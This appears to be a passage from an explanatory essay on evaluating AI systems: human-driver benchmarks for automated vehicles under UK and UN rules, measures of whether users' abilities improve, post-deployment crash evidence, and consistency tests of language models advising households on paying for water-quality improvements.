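The section of the Act that sets this standard doesn't define such a driver. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation with a draft of the principles, reports that an earlier request for evidence produced no clear definition either. The draft lists ten principles, most of which describe good driving. For example, a vehicle should respond to hazards early, adapt to the weather and behave in a way that other road users understand. These principles leave a lot to judgment. A vehicle must take "safe, timely and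 contextually appropriate action" to avoid harm, but the draft doesn't specify how many seconds count as timely.

The government says the standard is higher than that of an average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired. Some respondents still thought it too low for a machine that never gets tired. Others replied, in effect, that a stricter standard would delay vehicles that could already save lives. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific version, which defines the careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to start training as a driving examiner.

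Under the tenth principle, a developer who compares a vehicle with human drivers should use drivers from comparable places who are sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obedient to traffic rules. Most reference populations are defined by facts such as nationality or age, but this one depends on how people behave. Somebody has to decide what good driving is before collecting the data, so that decision can't come from the data. A developer of simulated traffic, by contrast, needs the impaired, distracted and rule-breaking drivers that this principle excludes.

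UN Regulation 157 goes further by quantifying a careful driver's performance. UNECE, the United Nations body that develops international vehicle rules, wrote it for automated lane-keeping systems, which can drive a car at up to 130 km/h. The regulation has fixed requirements for some situations, such as stopping behind a stationary vehicle. In other conditions, the system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver could". An annex offers two mathematical models of this driver as guidance for deciding which crashes the driver could have prevented.

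In the first model, another car cuts in from the next lane, and the driver reacts in three steps:

1. The driver notices the danger once the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane.
2. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. The braking reaches 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared, within 0.6 seconds.

The driver brakes only if the two cars would otherwise collide within two seconds, and never steers out of the way.

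Suppose the driver is travelling 10 metres per second faster than the other car. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres during the 1.15 seconds before braking starts, by another 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and by a further 3.9 metres before the speeds are equal. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 metres when the danger becomes noticeable. Under the model, the crash is preventable with a gap of 25 metres but not with 18. An automated system may, according to the annex, be able to avoid some crashes that a person could not, but the human standard alone doesn't require it to.

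The second model anticipates a collision from the paths of the two cars and brakes more gently when the danger is smaller.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 recorded near-crashes in which a car had cut in on an American driver. They replaced the driver's reaction in each recording with each model's response. The real drivers had all avoided a crash, but 24 of the 38 events would have ended in one if the driver had not reacted.

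The first model braked later than the person in 27 of the 34 events where it braked, typically by half a second, and it crashed three times. Its reaction time is the same however fast the other car moves across, and all three crashes involved fast movements. The second model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the person in 28 of the 38 events. In five events it braked more than two seconds earlier, and in one it reacted to a car that was still two lanes away.

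Choosing only near-crashes could make the real drivers look better than they were. This probably matters little, since only 3 of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. The drivers were also younger than American drivers in general, and Olleja and colleagues think they were closer to average drivers than to careful ones. If so, a model of a careful driver should have braked earlier than they did. That would make the first model's delay more worrying and some of the second model's caution more reasonable.

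An inaccurate model of a human driver can make the standard too low or too high. If the model reacts too slowly, a system can pass even though it would crash where an ordinary person would not. If the model brakes at every small movement, it avoids crashes that even a careful person could not, so the system has to meet a standard above human ability.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* identifies these as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which keep the competent and careful driver as the minimum standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal on how to interpret that term. Manufacturers would explain how they define and apply it, using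 a model driver, a list of behaviours or a combination, and no approach would count as better than another. This would avoid writing a bad model into law, but it would also let two manufacturers claim to meet the same standard while comparing their vehicles with different drivers.

None of these rules requires a vehicle to imitate human driving. Regulation 157 requires lane changes to be predictable for other road users and sets rules for using the indicators, but a car can meet both requirements without steering like a person.

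### Whether users do better

Some researchers propose criteria that keep the emphasis on real conditions but make no reference to human-likeness. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, want evaluations to measure how a system changes what its users can do. They write this as

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}},$$

where $C$ is a list of measurements of a person's ability to achieve a goal, such as the quality of their decisions or how much they remember. They keep the measurements separate, because a single total could hide a loss in one of them, and report them separately for different groups of users. They also distinguish between what people can do with the system and what they can do without it afterwards.

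Imagine two groups of students who take the same tests, with marks out of 100.

| | Before the course | During the course | A month later, without a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with a chatbot | 50 | 80 | 58 |
| Students without one | 50 | 60 | 65 |

A month after the course, the students who used the chatbot score 8 marks higher than before they started, while the other students score 15 marks higher. This suggests that the chatbot reduced what its users learned, even though it looked very helpful during the course. A before-and-after comparison of the chatbot users alone would count it as a success, so the formula needs a comparison group whenever people would have improved anyway.

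For a tutoring company, comparing two groups of students on a later test is a better way to judge a chatbot than measuring its agreement with human teachers, because the company wants students to learn, and a chatbot might help them learn by explaining things in ways no teacher would. The comparison is also much more expensive, since someone has to recruit both groups, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the students take the test.

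It also takes the user's goal for granted. A system that helped people write more convincing phishing emails would greatly increase their ability to get what they wanted. Mondal and Bhardwaj partly address this by asking evaluators to list everyone a system affects and what each person wants, but evaluators still have to decide what to do when those interests conflict.

### What happens after release

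A closely related approach is to observe what a system does once people use it. The UK consultation cites research by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. This measures the outcome that matters most, in real traffic, whether or not the cars drove like people. However, it doesn't show how the cars compare with careful and competent drivers, who presumably crash less often than average.

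Evidence of this kind takes a long time to collect when the events are rare. Suppose careful drivers have one serious crash every 10 million miles. A fleet that was exactly as safe would have about a 5% chance ($e^{-3}$) of driving 30 million miles without one. A new fleet would therefore need about 30 million miles without a serious crash before anyone could be reasonably confident that it was safer. The UK government decided against a numerical safety target partly because it doesn't expect early deployments to provide enough data. The results would also arrive too late to help decide whether to allow the vehicles on the road.

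For chatbots and office software, even defining the outcome can be difficult. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a plan called FRAME, in which large panels of people would use commercial AI systems for everyday tasks and report how they adapted them, worked around them or gave up. The organisers would turn these reports into indicators that companies could compare. A company could then find out, for example, whether a system that writes correct summaries saves staff any time once they have checked the summaries.

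The panels would work in a controlled environment, with substitute tasks where real ones could be harmful. This protects participants and makes results easier to compare, but it loses some of the realism that motivates the plan. Someone who pretends to be in debt may accept a chatbot's advice more readily than someone who has to live with the consequences. Observing real users avoids this problem, but they may suffer the harm that the evaluation is meant to detect.

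### Consistent advice

Alexander and Kling propose a cheaper method for questions that have no known answer. Economists have long used surveys to estimate what people would pay for things that nobody sells, such as clean rivers. They can't check the answers against a market price, so they check whether the answers change when they should. For example, support for a policy should fall as its cost rises, and people should value a larger improvement at least as much as a smaller one that it includes.

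The researchers gave six language models a published survey about water quality. Each model advised a household of four on whether to vote for an improvement that would cost it between $20 and $3,000 a year in tax. They varied the improvement, the region and the household's income, and collected 16,200 votes. They made the models advisers rather than respondents because a person who offers less money for a larger improvement may have trouble with the question, but an adviser who recommends this has made a mistake.

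Two of the older models often failed the simplest test. For a household with an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even at $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini recommended yes 87% of the time at that price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price in some cases, but in five of eight comparisons they valued an improvement to the whole region less than the same improvement to one local area within it. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test of this kind that the researchers could score.

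People's answers to the original survey don't clearly pass the test about regions. On average, they valued a one-level improvement at $316 a year for their local area and $300 for the whole region, and they also valued the other two improvements more highly for the local area. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the size of people's local areas varied. But a model that copied the human averages would score slightly worse for consistency than one that departed from them in the right direction.

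A test like this takes days instead of months and needs no human participants. But it needs a theory of what should and shouldn't change the answer, which is easier to find for taxes and rivers than for advice about a friendship. A model could also pass by applying a simple rule, such as recommending a fixed share of income and reducing it with distance, while ignoring everything else in the question.

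Most importantly, consistent advice can still be bad. At an income of $75,000, Claude Sonnet 5's estimates averaged about four times the human ones, and GPT-5.6 Terra's about six times. For the one-level improvement to the local area, Claude Sonnet 5's answers implied a value of $1,155 a year, compared with $316 for people's answers. A household can't tell from the consistency tests which of these figures is closer to what it should pay.
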